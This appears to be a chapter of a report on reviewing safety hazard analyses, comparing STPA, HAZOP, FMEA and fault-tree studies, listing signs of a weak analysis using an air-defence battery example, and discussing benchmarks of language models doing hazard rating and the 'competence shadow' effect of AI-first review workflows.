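Unlike accident investigators, reviewers who have to accept or reject a finished hazard analysis don't know which hazard will matter. The documents may list hundreds of scenarios, but they can't show what the analysts overlooked. Reviewers can start with the method the analysts used, since several studies have applied two or more methods to the same system.

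### Comparisons on the same system

In 2026, Leveson made a new case for STPA to the process industry. She argues that the older methods look for failures and deviations, so they can miss causes such as software that works as intended but is unsafe, and operators who are confused about the state of the system.

Her main evidence is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience analysed its carbon dioxide removal system and produced 436 actions. None of them required the supply of seal gas to stop when another unit tripped, and this gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Experts in STPA then analysed the same system using only design information from before the plant opened, without knowing about the fire. They identified the fire's causes with less than half the people and time that the HAZOP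 had needed.

The experienced teams and the hidden incident make this study a better test than most. But the researchers applied STPA to a plant where HAZOP had already missed something important. When HAZOP prevents an accident, there is no accident to test STPA against, so the study can't show how often STPA misses what HAZOP catches. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, also appears to have co-written the study. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist, and says many published ones set HAZOP experts against STPA beginners.

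Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: a train door, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. On average, STPA produced 44% of the software safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also took longest, at 116 minutes compared with 94 and 88.

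The paper calls these percentages "recall", but they are shares of everything the students wrote down, not of a known list of dangers. A method that encourages long lists would therefore score well even if many entries were unimportant. STPA's lead over FMEA was small when measured by the number of different types of requirement found (70% against 63%), while fault trees reached 40%. The results also rest on only nine group reports, and the researchers' own group was developing software for STPA.

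Two studies by outsiders found less difference between STPA and other methods. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) had three researchers apply STPA and two others apply HAZOP to driverless vehicles in a port. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) reported that the two methods gave similar results for a car's collision avoidance system. The STPA analysis came from an earlier study by the same first author, so its findings may have helped the FMEA.

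Other studies favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* found STPA preferable to functional hazard analysis for systems with a lot of interacting software. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four newer methods with a benchmark analysis, and STPA performed best overall. However, only one analyst used each method, so STPA's result may reflect the skill of the analyst who used it.

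This evidence doesn't justify rejecting an analysis merely because it used HAZOP. But as Heikkilä and colleagues explain, HAZOP looks for deviations from the intended design and assumes that the design itself is safe. A HAZOP of a decision aid therefore also needs a search for cases in which everything works as designed and a person still gets the wrong information.

### Completeness, agreement and ranking

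No method can guarantee that the list is complete. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, points out that nobody can verify before a system enters service that an analysis has found every danger. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, describes a fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system that included a missing alert but not an alert that the air traffic controller failed to see. STPA's list of contexts can have similar gaps.

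Two teams analyzing the same system separately can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is 60. Together the teams have listed 50, so about 10 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

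Analysts don't reliably agree with each other either, or even with their own earlier work. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) measured how consistent three methods were when the same analyst repeated the work, and how closely their results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate results on both measures. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a study of one of the other two methods, found that individuals performed poorly but that pooling their analyses significantly improved the results. It is therefore reasonable to ask for at least two analysts who worked separately before combining their lists. Some disagreement between them is normal and is no reason to reject the result.

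Ranking is also difficult when a team has hundreds of entries. STPA doesn't provide probabilities, and the dispute over whether to assign them to human error makes any numerical ranking of people's decisions doubtful. FMEA does provide a ranking. In the version Sulaman and colleagues used, analysts score severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. In an invented example, shooting down an airliner scores 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 and a flickering screen scores 2 × 4 × 3 = 24, so the flickering screen ranks higher. It seems safer to sort scenarios by their worst loss and then start with those that have no independent safeguard.

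### Harel's criticism of STPA

*STPD* (Harel, 2026) argues that STPA can't cope with the complexity of modern systems. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so 20 true-or-false conditions already give more than a million combinations. STPA requires engineers to list the unsafe commands in advance, yet AI components and their surroundings keep changing. The list also becomes laborious to produce and hard to prioritise.

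One of Harel's examples is a wrong-target accident near Kandahar in 2001. Somebody replaced the battery in a GPS unit, which reset the unit and made it give its own position instead of the target's. Harel wants systems to check during operation that all their parts are working on the same task with the same assumptions, and to switch to a safe mode if they are not.

The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because STPA can cover many situations in a single row, such as "The aircraft is civilian or friendly", instead of examining every state separately. The argument about change is stronger, because nobody can analyse a future retrained version of an aid in advance. But checks during operation would not remove the need for analysis. At the battery, the fire-control computer could refuse to fire whenever the aid and air traffic control had different air routes. This would protect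 airliners, but refusing to fire is not safe when an attacker is approaching. Designers would also have to decide in advance what to compare. Harel acknowledges that the proposal makes analysis more complex and still needs empirical validation.

As a partial answer, Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and monitoring whether they remain true. At Shell's Moerdijk plant, a check for changes to the catalyst could have shown that the old safety tests no longer applied. The changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, though without an explosion. An analysis should therefore list its assumptions and name the person who monitors each one.

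### Five signs of a weak analysis

The following faults are easy to find without repeating the whole analysis. The entries are invented for the battery.

| Sign | Faulty entry | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario ends at "operator error" | The officer does not cancel after the mark changes to "friendly" (operator error). | The mark changes to "friendly" while the missile is in flight. Only its colour changes, and marks change so often that officers have stopped reacting. The officer is busy with another track and does not cancel. |
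| The requirement only tells people to be careful | Officers must take special care near the air route. | The console must lock "authorise" for tracks within 5 km of the air route until air traffic control's identification appears or air-defence command overrides the lock. Test: in 200 replayed tracks, it never unlocks otherwise. |
| The AI is always right | The aid tells the officer what the aircraft is. | The aid gives an estimate, which may be wrong. Scenario: an airliner's transponder fails, the aid marks it hostile, and the officer has no other source. |
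| There is no scenario for stale data | The radar shows the officer where the aircraft is. | The radar link freezes for 15 seconds and the screen keeps showing the old position. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is now 3.75 km away from it. |
| Nobody updated the analysis after retraining | The developer retrained the aid in June. The screen looks the same, so the March analysis still applies. | After the June retraining, engineers replayed the test tracks. The aid now marks 6% of helicopters hostile instead of 1%. Analysts reopened every scenario that relies on its error rate and added one about rescue helicopters. |

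The first fault arises partly because analysts stop too early. Thomas notes that fault trees have no rule for when to stop, and that people often stop when the causes become complicated or are no longer obvious. The collision avoidance tree, for example, stops at a controller who believes that an alert is false. Designers can't do much about that belief until somebody finds its cause, which may be that the system has given too many false alarms.

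A scenario can also depend on a person's response without mentioning an error. Aircraft safety analyses describe how the crew should react to each failure. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report that crews don't always react as designers expect, and that the industry has no well-established guidance for validating these expectations. If the battery's analysis contains the claim "the officer will notice and cancel", the reviewer should ask for simulator results.

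A reviewer can also check what the analysis changed. Leveson warns that late in a project, people are under strong pressure not to find problems that would require a redesign. After a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, an official review found that the safety work on the aircraft had concentrated on showing it was safe instead of looking for unsafe features. By contrast, the analysis of the breast-screening robot changed all 19 original requirements. If an analysis changed nothing, the design may already have been excellent, but the reviewer should ask when the analysts did the work and whether anyone was still willing to change the design.

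If an older version of the system has had an incident, a reviewer who can plan ahead could withhold it from the analysts and see whether they describe something similar, as in the fertilizer plant's test. If they don't, the reviewer has a good reason to send the analysis back. A match would be encouraging, but one incident provides little evidence about the rest of the list.

### Hazard analysis by language models

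Language models can fill in a hazard table in minutes, so a reviewer may not know how much of an analysis people wrote. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from the car industry about unintended vehicle acceleration and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Under the industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A fixed table turns these ratings into a safety level or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough.

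The models were good at identifying who was in danger but poor at rating the risk. Their best score for the safety level was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A few simple rules, such as rating every case with a pedestrian as severe, scored 0.17, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models more often made the dangerous mistake of rating cases that needed special safety measures as needing none. The share of such cases they got wrong in this way rose from 15% to 41%.

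Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts of hazards as plausible, but such accounts can omit important details. When the researchers compared each account with the experts' chain of events, no model scored above 0.2 out of 1. In one case, the model left out that the road ran downhill and that the next car was 33 metres ahead, details that affect whether the driver can avoid a crash. A similar omission at the battery would be to describe a wrong engagement without mentioning the air route.

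The benchmark covers only one malfunction and takes the experts' ratings as correct, although pairs of engineers initially agreed on only about 90% of them. Models newer than the nine tested may do better. However, Siddique summarises two earlier studies, both from 2025, that point in a similar direction. In one, by Qi and colleagues, only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four models were valid. In the other, by Collier and colleagues, models coped with creative hazard identification but struggled with numerical risk assessment. Language models therefore seem more useful for suggesting scenarios than for deciding which ones matter.

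### The competence shadow

A person who reviews a model's table can correct a wrong entry, but a missing one is much harder to notice. Siddique argues that the table makes this worse by narrowing what the reviewer looks for, and calls the effect the "competence shadow". Reviewers take their sense of which kinds of hazard are relevant from the table, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt their own ideas when the AI didn't list them. Managers who see how quickly the AI works may also shorten the schedule.

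Siddique multiplies these effects. In the paper's example, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. A person reviewing the AI's analysis can still imagine 80% of the possible hazards, spends 30% of their effort looking for new ones, keeps 70% of the ideas that the AI lacked and has 60% of the usual time. The product of these four figures is about 10%, so the reviewer finds about 9% of what the AI missed (10% of 85%), instead of 85%. Together, the AI and the reviewer find 65% + 9% × 35%, or about 68%, of the hazards, which is less than the person finds alone.

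| Workflow | How it works | Dangers found in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI writes the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Separate | Three people and the AI work independently, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| AI as assistant | People do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Person first | A person completes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

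Siddique recommends choosing a workflow for each activity instead of using one for the whole project. AI-first work is acceptable only if there is evidence that the AI is good enough at the task, which Siddique considers unlikely for most safety analysis today. People's time for analysis also needs protecting, even if the AI appears to save a lot of it.

Nobody has tested these recommendations on safety engineers. Siddique says that the percentages are illustrative and calls for controlled studies of each workflow. The comparison is uneven because the separate workflow has three people and the AI-first one has a single reviewer. With three reviewers, the paper's formula gives 73% for AI-first work. Taking the AI out of the separate workflow still leaves 88%, so nearly all of its advantage comes from having three people. The 90% for the person-first workflow does not account for time pressure,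 which the paper says still applies. It would fall to 81% if time pressure reduced what the person finds by 15%. The paper also miscalculates the threshold for AI-first work. It says the AI must find at least 74% of the dangers to match the person alone, but its own formula gives 84%.

Analysts who write their own list before consulting the AI may be less influenced by it, like the veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first. The direction of this effect is more convincing than its measured size. Writing the list first adds little work if the analysts would have done a full analysis anyway, and it leaves a dated record of what they found without help.

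Siddique suggests that assessors ask which workflow the team used for each activity, whether the AI was good enough for it, and where each safety claim came from. If a model produced 95 of the battery's 100 scenarios and the analysts changed only the wording, the reviewer has little evidence that anyone looked for what the model missed. Before accepting the analysis, the reviewer could ask two people who have not seen it to analyse one important command, such as "authorise engagement", and then compare their scenarios with the model's.
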